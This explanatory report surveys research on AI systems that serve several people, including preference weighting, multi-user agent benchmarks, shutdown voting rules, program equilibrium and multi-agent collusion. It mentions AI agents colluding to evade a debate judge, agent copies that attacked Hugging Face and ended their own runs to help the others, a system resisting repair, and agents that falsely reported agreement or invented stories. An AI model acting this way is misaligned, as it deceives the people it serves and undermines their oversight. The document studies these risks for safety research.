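Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that fixed weights are no longer enough when people have different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

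If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. They both prefer this plan, which is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights can't give them both 27.

Their general result says how the weights have to change. The robot judges each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs. It then multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed. With two people, it chooses the action that maximises

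w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(utility₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(utility₂),

where w is a person's starting weight, P is the probability they gave to the observations, and E is the utility they would now expect from the action.

Suppose Mara and Ben share an assistant that will run their stall at a festival, and it starts by giving their wishes equal weight. Mara thinks the chance of rain on the first day is 0.8, while Ben thinks it is 0.2. It rains, so Mara's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, their weights are now 0.8 and 0.2. If they make the same forecasts for the second day, rain would change the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a dry day would make them equal again. After five wet days with the same forecasts, Mara's wishes count more than a thousand times as much as Ben's.

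A statistician would use a similar calculation to decide which forecaster to believe, but here the weights determine how much each person's wishes count, even on questions unrelated to the weather. Ben could therefore lose his say over what the stall sells, even if he knows more than Mara about bread.

### Would the loser still accept the plan?

Bob has good reason to agree to the bet before anyone sees the cake, but once the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing and would prefer half. Critch and Russell accept that their plan is useful only if people remain willing to honour it after losing. They leave for later work the case where people keep some control over the system after building it.

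That case matters because the bet works only if Bob can't back out. If either person can insist on an equal split after seeing the cake, the loser always will, and both will get 20 instead of the 27 they expected.

The bet may still be a bad idea. The equal split gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever colour the cake is. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each averages only 15 from the bet. They both prefer it because each is confident that the other is wrong, and at least one of them is badly mistaken.

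It would often be better for them to talk first. Critch and Krueger cite a theorem by Robert Aumann about two people who start with the same beliefs and update them correctly on different evidence. If their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people could bring their estimates to within 0.1 of each other by exchanging roughly 100 bits. Real people don't start with the same beliefs or update them perfectly, so some disagreements will remain. Critch and Krueger suggest building AI services that help people resolve the others, but warn that such a service might manipulate people, or push them to agree even when that leads them away from the truth.

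Critch studied shared systems mainly to prevent races to build AI. Two countries that can't agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do may each rush to build their own. They are more likely to share a system if both find the plan for it attractive, and a bet that both expect to win can make the plan more attractive. But the country that loses the bet may be able to start building its own system again, so a broken promise would do the most damage in this situation.

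### Games with several principals

In the one-person assistance game, the human and the robot share a reward function, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to a robot that serves N people. Each person has their own reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them, such as the total or the reward of whoever does worst. The robot's aim now differs from each person's, so a person may gain by misleading it.

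The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this game. If people care little about their own demonstrations compared with what the robot does later, only two kinds of predictable rule let everyone safely ignore what the others are doing. Either the robot chooses between two possible courses of action, or one person decides.

They also tested this on a small grid, where two simulated people each showed the robot a route. When the two had similar tastes, the second person did best by being honest. When they valued quite different things, she did better by showing a route she wouldn't have chosen for herself. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) wrote a follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They proved that, for a common type of learning method, a computer can quickly find the best misleading route. The person only has to exaggerate, as Chloe did about the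 cash reserve.

Even if the partners act honestly, the robot may not learn enough to choose well for all of them. Suppose each of the three partners has a different favourite loaf, worth 0.6 to them and nothing to the others, and a plain loaf is worth 0.4 to each. The plain loaf is worth 1.2 in total, twice as much as any favourite, but if the partners always bake their favourites, the robot never learns that anyone likes it. A robot that serves several people therefore needs to learn more than what each chooses when left alone, which would be enough if it served only one. One method in the July paper carries out a person's choice only if they haven't chosen it before, which makes them reveal their second and third choices.

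The follow-up paper's main idea is to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Suppose Ben gets 10 from baking the bread he wants, but only 4 from baking a batch that exaggerates his love of rye. If the exaggeration makes the robot's next batch worth 5 more to him, lying loses him 6 and gains him 5, so he is honest. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, honesty is always best. In one simple vote with three voters and three options, a voter could gain by lying under a third of their possible preferences. That fell to a ninth when the demonstration mattered as much as the outcome.

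This remedy works worst for the most useful robots. If Ben's robot bakes ten more batches instead of one, he gains 50 from the lie and still loses only 6. A powerful AI system would do far more work than the people who taught it, so they would have much more to gain by misleading it.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, while the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment that many other users didn't want. The pranksters got their way by sending many extreme messages, which took almost no effort.

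### What happens to a 60/40 split

Developers who train a language model on human ratings also combine the wishes of many people. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The standard reward model turns this into a difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

The score gap doesn't show whether the raters disagreed or were undecided. Even if 40% of them firmly prefer B, training rewards the model for giving A.

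Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a voting rule called *Borda count* if the data are unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. The reward model then ranks each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

This can reverse the 60/40 split. Suppose there is a third answer, C. The 60% prefer A to B and B to C, while the 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, so A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70%. Fitting the standard formula to these figures puts B about 0.31 points above A, although most raters rank A first. Adding C to the data has reversed the order of A and B, which violates Arrow's third property.

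In an example with more serious consequences from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grants is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, but in a simple comparison the students would still favour leaving them out by four to one.

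The problem is milder when the raters' differences have the same pattern for every answer, because the reward model then generally ranks the answers by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover that order in every case. Counting strong preferences more heavily could let a small group with extreme wishes decide the result. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, as Chloe did under averaging.

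Their own method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, so that developers can detect disagreement from a wide range. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method had no information about the two instructions, but it found more unexplained variation in the combined data than in either half. A cautious version, which scored each answer near the bottom of its range, reduced the share of tricky prompts on which the reward model gave a harmful answer the higher score from 25% to 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

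This is useful evidence that developers can detect disagreement, although the disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, not two communities with different values. Someone still has to decide what the model should do about the disagreement. Cautious scoring favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so it might also have removed the Pell Grant advice if the richer students had found it annoying enough.

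### Ranking the principals

Companies that publish rules for their models mostly rank principals instead of weighing them against each other. OpenAI tells its models to put OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, so the ranking matters mainly when instructions conflict.

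Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order but allows for more judgement. Its chapter *Understanding Principals* says that Anthropic has the highest authority and that the company's decisions are those made through its official processes. This treats Anthropic as a single stakeholder, even when its staff disagree. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor praises the document for being open about awkward matters, such as the fact that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users.

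A strict ranking avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by making whoever ranks first a dictator. Those lower down decide only what those above them leave open. This is reasonable for a business product such as a bank's chatbot, since the bank doesn't want customers to vote on its security rules.

But these are rankings of roles, and Mara, Ben and Chloe are all users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, says that among instructions of the same rank, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. That works well for one person who changes her mind. With three partners, it means that whoever typed last gets their way. If Mara tells the assistant at nine o'clock to wait and Ben tells it at ten to pay the mill, it pays.

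Companies have also asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The organisers left out statements that lacked broad support across the groups they found among participants. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it doesn't help with questions that divided people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) invites public discussion and promises updates based on feedback, though the company decides which suggestions to adopt.

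### Assistants with several users

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 language models could serve several people at once. They point out that the usual chat format has only one user role, so when several people write to the same assistant, the software puts all their messages in that role, with a name in front of each. In some research from 2025, assistants collected information from several people, but on behalf of one user.

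The new tests had three parts:

- *Conflicting instructions.* A chief executive might tell the assistant to stop developing a product while an engineer tells it to continue. The model must choose which requests to accept, based on the users' authority and the company's interests, and then carry them out.
- *Confidential information.* The model guards something like a salary database. It must answer the head of personnel and refuse an engineer, who may lie about having permission.
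- *Arranging a meeting.* The model must find a time that suits everyone, which may mean asking people for details they haven't mentioned.

These are the scores out of 100 for the four models with the highest averages:

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
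| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Models were also worse at following instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for carrying out requests fell from 94.2 to 86.8. Secrets were harder to keep in long conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A company that tests its assistant with a single question could easily miss this decline.

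Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed one time in five, and success rates fell as groups grew. Weaker models sometimes announced that everyone had agreed when one person had said they couldn't come.

The people in these tests were fictional, and another language model played them in the second and third parts. Success at arranging meetings depended partly on which model played them. The conflicts had correct answers because Yang and colleagues had fixed each user's authority or said that everyone's availability counted equally. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A model could therefore score 100 on every part and still be unable to resolve the dispute over the mill's invoice.

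Studies also differ in how they measure whose instruction a model follows. In the first part, Yang and colleagues ask the model to list the requests it accepts. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), an October study of conflicting instructions, measures what the model does, such as which of five tools it uses first or where it saves a file. The model's actions are a better guide for assistants that can spend money, since a model might list the right instruction and then follow another.

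### Who can switch it off?

Whatever rule the partners choose for ordinary decisions, they may want a way to stop the assistant when it goes wrong. Critch and Krueger describe two rules for shutting down a system with several overseers, one that requires all of them to agree and one that lets any one of them do it alone. They think each might suit different systems.

Suppose there are three overseers. If the system becomes dangerous, each has a 90% chance of noticing and voting to stop it. If it is safe, each has a 5% chance of voting to stop it by mistake. Assuming that they judge independently:

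| Votes needed to shut down | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

If the danger is human extinction and an unnecessary shutdown wastes a day's work, any one overseer should be able to stop the system. If the system runs a hospital's equipment, shutting it down by mistake could kill people, so requiring two votes may be better. Extra votes provide less protection if the overseers all rely on the same misleading report.

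The choice also affects bargaining. Suppose Bob can switch off the robot before it hands over the red cake, leaving nobody with any. He was going to get nothing anyway, so he can threaten to do this unless Alice gives him half. If both of them must agree to a shutdown, Alice can ignore the threat, but she could also block a shutdown when the robot is dangerous mostly to Bob. One compromise would be to let either person pause the system briefly and have an outsider decide whether it should start again.

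Critch and Krueger also suggest controls that work before anything goes wrong. The simplest is a system that won't run until several people have entered their passwords, so any one of them can stop it by refusing. Overseers who don't trust passwords could each keep a physically separate part of the system. Two rival institutes could give each other some control over how they use a dangerous technology, so that neither could take a risk the other found unacceptable.

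## What is studied when many people each use AI systems that interact?

Rivals who can't agree to share one AI system will each use their own. As in the flour shortage, the result can be bad for all of them even if every system obeys its owner. Research on multi/multi delegation studies how to prevent such results when nobody directs all the systems.

### Four directions from 2020

Critch and Krueger list four research directions for this case. The first is to find *capacity oversight criteria*, which would sort computing projects into those that are obviously safe, those that need the developer's own precautions, those that need an outside regulator, and those that nobody should attempt. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, because researchers can't find the boundaries by building unstoppable systems. Researchers could measure how much extra processing speed or memory one player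 needs to dominate another, then look for a theory that predicts the winner without running the match. Two countries could use the theory in a treaty against building AI that would let either dominate the other. But the experiments might produce systems with a general tendency to dominate.

The second direction, *social contract learning*, aims to teach AI systems to respect norms that nobody has stated to them. Critch and Krueger give the example of Alice and Bob, who work for different companies and are on a date. Alice offers to have her company buy widgets from Bob's at an exorbitant price. Bob's company would profit, and he hasn't read the relevant law, but he may still refuse because Alice is betraying her employer. An AI sales agent that only maximized its owner's revenue would accept.

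The third is *reimplementation security*, preventing people from altering an AI system in ways that endanger others. Developers could scramble the code so that people can use the system but can't easily understand or change it. They could also let engineers work on a system without seeing all of its code. Critch and Krueger compare reimplementation security to drug tests for an employee who can make large payments from the company's account. They warn that a dangerous system could use the same techniques to stop anyone from repairing it.

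The last direction concerns *human-compatible equilibria*, stable arrangements in which nobody has a reason to replace the people with machines. It builds on an idea from game theory about programs that can read each other's code.

### Cooperation between identical programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which people submit computer programs to choose their moves for them. Each program can read the others' code before choosing.

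Suppose there are only two bakeries, Mara's and a rival's, and each can pay the mill on the due date or pay early. The payoffs are the same as for firms A and B: 3 each if both wait, 1 each if both pay early, and 4 to 0 in favour of the early payer if only one does. If the owners choose directly, both pay early. Now suppose each owner submits this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, wait. Otherwise, pay early.*

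1. The texts match, so both programs wait and each owner gets 3.
2. The rival considers switching to a program that always pays early. The texts would then differ, so Mara's program would also pay early, and the rival would get 1.
3. A different program that waits would be even worse for the rival, because Mara's program would still pay early and leave the rival with 0.
4. The rival therefore keeps the original program, and Mara does the same for the same reasons.

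This is a *program equilibrium*, which means that no player can gain by replacing only their own program. The bakeries need a guarantee that the programs they read are the ones that will run, but they don't need a court, a fine or a second round. Without that guarantee, the rival could swap programs after Mara's program had read the old one, and get 4.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that in any game a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs that some combination of their strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. To enforce these payoffs, the programs punish anyone who submits a different text.

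This includes unfair outcomes. For example, the programs could have the rival always wait while Mara pays early 60% of the time. Mara would get 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 on average, and the rival would get 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The rival would still have no reason to switch, because it would then get at most 1. Two programs that always pay early are also in equilibrium. So the theorem shows that the bakeries can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate or divide the gains fairly.

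### Cooperation between different programs

Critch (2016) called the test for identical programs "a fragile condition". If the rival's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both bakeries pay early, even though the two programs are meant to do the same thing.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that waits with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program to see how it would respond, then copies that response. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 5% chance of waiting, which ends the chain of simulations after an average of 20 steps. All the others then copy the program that waited. Against a bakery that always pays early, this program waits only 5% of the time, so the other owner gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, much less than the 3 from cooperating.

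The other approach is to use mathematical proof. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate if they can prove something suitable about their opponent, but their results assumed unlimited time for finding proofs. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, extended the approach to programs with limited computing resources. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the bakery game, it works like this:

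*Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will wait when it meets me. If there is one, wait. Otherwise, pay early.*

If the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can exploit this program, because it waits only when the other program will wait too. The outcome is harder to see when two copies meet, since each waits only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that neither copy would find a proof and both would defect.

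In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. Here C is "both copies wait". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence, Ψ, that says "if this sentence is provable, both copies wait". Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves like this.
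2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both copies wait.
3. Each copy finds the proof and waits, because that is what its code tells it to do. So if Ψ is provable, both copies wait.
4. But this is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 2 and 3 have proved Ψ. Both copies therefore wait.

The full theorem also has to show that these proofs fit within k characters. Searching every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the programs could try a known proof first. Critch and colleagues say the programs would then finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

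A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. By the same logic, two copies of this program defect against each other if k is large, because a proof that they will defect makes them defect. With a limit of 10 characters, the trusting program can't even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets exploited. Critch and colleagues conclude that before institutions open their records to each other, they should adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will.

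It is also hard to predict what happens when different programs meet. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the meeting between DUPOC and the trusting program as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) say they have solved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. But some different designs can cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that looks for a proof. Such cooperation would help bakeries that buy their assistants from different companies.

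### Can a neural network show its code?

Most modern AI assistants are neural networks, whose behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training. Reading an assistant's "source code" would mean reading those numbers, the short program that runs them and the owner's instructions.

This causes trouble for all three methods. Even if both bakeries use the same model, Mara's instructions mention her own accounts and limits, so the texts won't be identical. Her rival's assistant could simulate hers if it had a copy, but many developers keep the numbers that make up their models secret. The rival could also use the copy to find out the highest price Mara would pay. And nobody knows how to prove in general what a large language model will do in a negotiation, so DUPOC would pay early, as it would with any other program too complex to analyse.

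Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of DUPOC that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 0.99, two copies both cooperate at least 98% of the time. This version allows for the randomness in a language model's answers, but it still requires a proof that the opponent will cooperate with at least 99% probability.

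A more practical approach might be to put a small, readable program between the neural network and the bank account. The network could negotiate freely, but the program would block early payments to the mill unless the rival's program also paid early. The rival would then have to verify only the small program. However, the program wouldn't stop the network from acting by other routes, such as lying to the mill in an email.

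Two of Critch and Krueger's directions also conflict. Scrambling a system's code protects the system from tampering, but also stops other people's systems from checking that it will cooperate. An inspector whom both owners trust could examine the original code and certify what it does, though the owners would then depend on the inspector's honesty and skill.

### Roles that people can keep

People are even harder to inspect than neural networks. Suppose the mill's AI gives 30 days' credit to any buyer whose payment it can verify in advance. A rival's assistant can show a program that guarantees payment, but Mara, who negotiates in person, can only promise to pay. She gets worse terms even if she always pays her bills, so she has a reason to let an AI negotiate for her.

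Critch and Krueger say people might also lose their roles because they are too slow or make worse decisions. In their example, Alice writes a blog to promote her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in getting pages to the top of Google's results, so she pays one to design her layout. Then she lets it choose her headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Alice is never in equilibrium as a blogger, because at each stage she does better by handing more of the work to the firm.

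They define a human-compatible equilibrium informally, using a human H, a program P and an AI system Q. Two conditions have to hold:

- P and Q are in a program equilibrium, so neither side gains by replacing its program.
- P's behaviour when it meets Q is an excellent prediction of what H would do.

If Mara is H and the mill's AI is Q, then P is a model of how Mara negotiates. An AI that could reason about P might be able to trust Mara without direct access to her thoughts. A game that rewards players only for being human is a trivial example of a setting where people are hard to replace, because nobody gains by sending a machine. Critch and Krueger want to know whether people are also hard to replace in more useful roles.

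This is still a proposal for research, and the second condition is very demanding. Mara may negotiate differently after a bad night's sleep, or once she learns that the mill has a model of her. The first condition concerns only the arrangement's stability, so Mara could keep her role in one that treats her badly. Critch and Krueger warn that this research might help people build networks of AI systems that work very stably with each other but poorly with humans.

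### Cooperative AI

A few months after Critch and Krueger's report, Dafoe and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a research programme on problems in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. The agents may be machines, people or both. Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to build machines with the abilities that cooperation requires, and to build tools that help whole populations cooperate. They describe four main abilities, which the flour shortage can illustrate:

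- *Understanding.* Mara's assistant has to work out that its rivals are paying early because they fear losing their place in the queue.
- *Communication.* It has to be able to propose that everyone wait, and the others have to understand the proposal.
- *Commitment.* The assistants need a way to make believable promises. Programs that can read each other are one such method.
- *Institutions.* If thirty bakeries are involved, it may be easier to persuade the mill to share out flour by a fixed rule than to get every pair of assistants to make a deal.

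Game theorists, economists and computer scientists had already worked on all of these. Dafoe and colleagues present cooperative AI as a bet that researchers in these fields will make more progress by talking to each other about AI.

Existing theory may not carry over to language models, however. Economists can prove that some *matching mechanisms*, which are rules for pairing people with things such as jobs or school places, have useful properties. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) investigates whether those properties still appear when language models make the choices for people. For example, a proof that honesty is the best policy under a mechanism doesn't help much if the agents don't recognise that it is.

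### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways that groups of AI systems can fail. *Miscoordination* happens when systems want compatible things but fail to act together. *Conflict* happens when they want different things and fail to reach a deal that would have been better for all of them. *Collusion* happens when they cooperate in a way that people don't want.

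| Failure | Example with the bakeries' assistants | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | They all book the same delivery slot, and the vans block the street | All the bakeries |
| Conflict | They keep paying earlier to get ahead of each other | All the bakeries |
| Collusion | They all keep the price of bread high | The customers |

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. A shared calendar could prevent the bakeries' traffic jam, and binding promises could prevent the race to pay early, but the bakeries' assistants could use the same calendar and promises to keep bread expensive.

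Hammond and colleagues also describe seven *risk factors* that can contribute to any of the three failures. The fast reactions between trading programs in the flash crash are an example of *destabilising dynamics*. *Emergent agency* occurs when a group acquires abilities or goals that its members didn't have individually, as OpenAI's test agents did on their message board. The other five are unequal information, the effects of connecting systems in networks, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, and the security of groups of agents. A single owner's systems can also miscoordinate or collude, so these failures aren't limited to multi/multi delegation.

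Letting programs read each other's code is the clearest case of a remedy that can also do harm. In debate, for example, two AI systems are supposed to expose each other's mistakes to a human judge. Suppose each would gain by exposing the other, but both would do better if neither did. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the judge wants the systems to defect by exposing each other. If they could read each other's code, each could commit to staying silent as long as the other did.

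Duclaux and colleagues studied how much this depends on the information the systems have about each other. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be using, rather than the opponent's text. At one extreme, these probabilities identify the opponent exactly, and at the other they give no information about it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that developed when more successful programs spread through a population. The experiments used one simple game, so they don't show how much information would make two language models collude. But they support the precaution of giving AI systems that check each other as little information about each other as possible.

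This may be difficult if both are copies of the same model, because each can learn a lot about the other just by considering what it would do itself. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that some ended their own runs to get information for the rest.

It can also be hard to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, cites other researchers who call this the *boundary problem*. A program that waits to pay the mill if its rival waits has the same structure as one that charges £5 a loaf if its rival does. A regulator who reads both programs would need to know how their actions affect the mill and the customers to decide which one to ban.

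### When AI agents trade for their owners

Several recent experiments have examined AI agents that bargain for different people. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had various language models negotiate purchases, with one agent acting for the consumer and another for the merchant. They found that some models got much better deals for their users than others, and called such deal-making an inherently imbalanced game.

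Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a $100 budget. Claude agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know about this difference or which run was real until they had answered a survey. The real run used only Opus agents. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then handed over the goods.

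The stronger model got better results for its owners:

| Comparison | Advantage of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price as a seller, for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price as a buyer, for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a person roughly an eighth of the price on a typical deal. In an extreme case, an Opus agent sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the differences are unlikely to come from people's bargaining skills or the quality of their belongings.

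Anthropic says that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Average fairness ratings were almost the same for deals made by Haiku (4.06) and Opus (4.05), on a scale where 4 was the fair midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time. So the survey gives little evidence that people noticed the difference, but it was too small to show that they didn't.

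How people told their agents to bargain also made surprisingly little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the gain came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay significantly less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its owner had requested. These results suggest that the prices owners named affected the deals more than the bargaining style they asked for.

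There were also ordinary single/single failures. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Another, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. A colleague who read the story would have been misled about the owner.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap items with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A used-car dealer's agent would probably try harder to exploit a weak opponent, perhaps by tricking it into revealing the most its owner would pay. Anthropic was also testing its own models. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of agent can affect what people pay, but the size of the effect could be very different in other markets.

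A higher price for the seller is a higher cost for the buyer, so price differences alone don't show whether a market is working well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms in supply chains, distinguishes between agents that create value, transfer it to the other side or destroy it. Suppose it costs the mill £250 to supply some flour that is worth £350 to Mara. Any price in between makes both better off, by £100 in total. If her agent pays £330 when it could have paid £300, it transfers £30 to the mill. If the agents haggle until it is too late to bake, they destroy the whole £100. If her agent pays £370, she ends up £20 worse off than with no deal.

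The study compares the agents' bargaining with what game theory predicts for rational firms when some information is private. Researchers can use this comparison to measure how well an agent served its owner, which a survey of owners' satisfaction can't do.

The price advantage in Project Deal was mostly a transfer between colleagues. A person gained by having a stronger agent than the others, but if everyone upgrades, the advantage disappears and they all pay for the better model. Upgrading could still be worthwhile if stronger agents find good trades that weaker ones miss. Opus users' two extra deals might be evidence of this, although some of those deals may otherwise have gone to Haiku users.

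## Are four cells the right way to divide delegation?

Critch and Krueger's taxonomy is easy to remember because it depends only on the number of humans and the number of AI systems. Most objections concern how to count them or what the counts leave out. Critch has since revised the scheme, and other researchers have proposed alternatives.

### Counting companies and copies

Whether a company is one stakeholder can depend on the decision. The three partners at Mara's bakery may agree about which flour to buy but disagree about when to pay for it. An assistant could then treat them as one stakeholder when it orders and as three when it pays. Critch and Krueger left open the question of when an institution counts as one stakeholder, and so there may be no single answer.

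Copies of an AI model are also hard to count. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies for a thousand customers. The copies share the same weights (the numbers set during training) but exchange no information while they run, so they are a thousand systems under the test of operational separation.

But copies tend to do the same thing in the same circumstances, even if they never communicate. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on large-scale risks from AI, gives the example of a bot that persuades someone to take a relaxing lunchtime walk in Central Park. If a million copies did this, the park would be terribly crowded. In another example, people download an advice chatbot that works offline. After it does well in a six-month test, more than half of people in their twenties start using it. Groups of friends all get the same advice to take some distance from whatever is causing them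 stress, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. The developers missed this because they hadn't tested the chatbot on groups of friends.

Critch and Russell suggest that each copy should have a rough count of the others running. Suppose the park has room for 10,000 extra visitors and everyone follows the bot's advice. If each of the million copies recommends the park with 1% probability, 10,000 people will come, give or take a few hundred. The copies don't need to share their decisions, but somebody has to give them the total number of copies, which is difficult if they are offline.

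This example supports Critch and Krueger's view that it may be useful to see the same thing both as one system and as many. Treating the copies as one system explains why they all gave the same advice, and we can see what information each one lacked by treating them as many.

### Aligned with whom?

Critch and Krueger concede that it is unclear what "aligned" means for a group of AI systems with different owners. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch imagines a world full of effective AI systems in which some people quickly become rich and others poor. He says the technology is then "aligned for some of them".

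Satisfying everyone gets harder as a group grows. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the set of preferences everyone shares shrinks rapidly as people are added. For example, if each person independently finds half of all plans acceptable, two people will both accept a quarter of them, but ten people will all accept only about one in a thousand. Real preferences overlap more than this, but the values everyone shares may be abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to guide an AI system.

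Critch and Krueger defend their approach by saying that they study delegation and extinction, which are easier to define. This works well for research on extinction, but most political arguments are about less extreme outcomes, such as some people getting rich while others get poor. The taxonomy can help researchers identify the type of problem they face, but they need another standard to judge whether they have solved it.

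### What two numbers leave out

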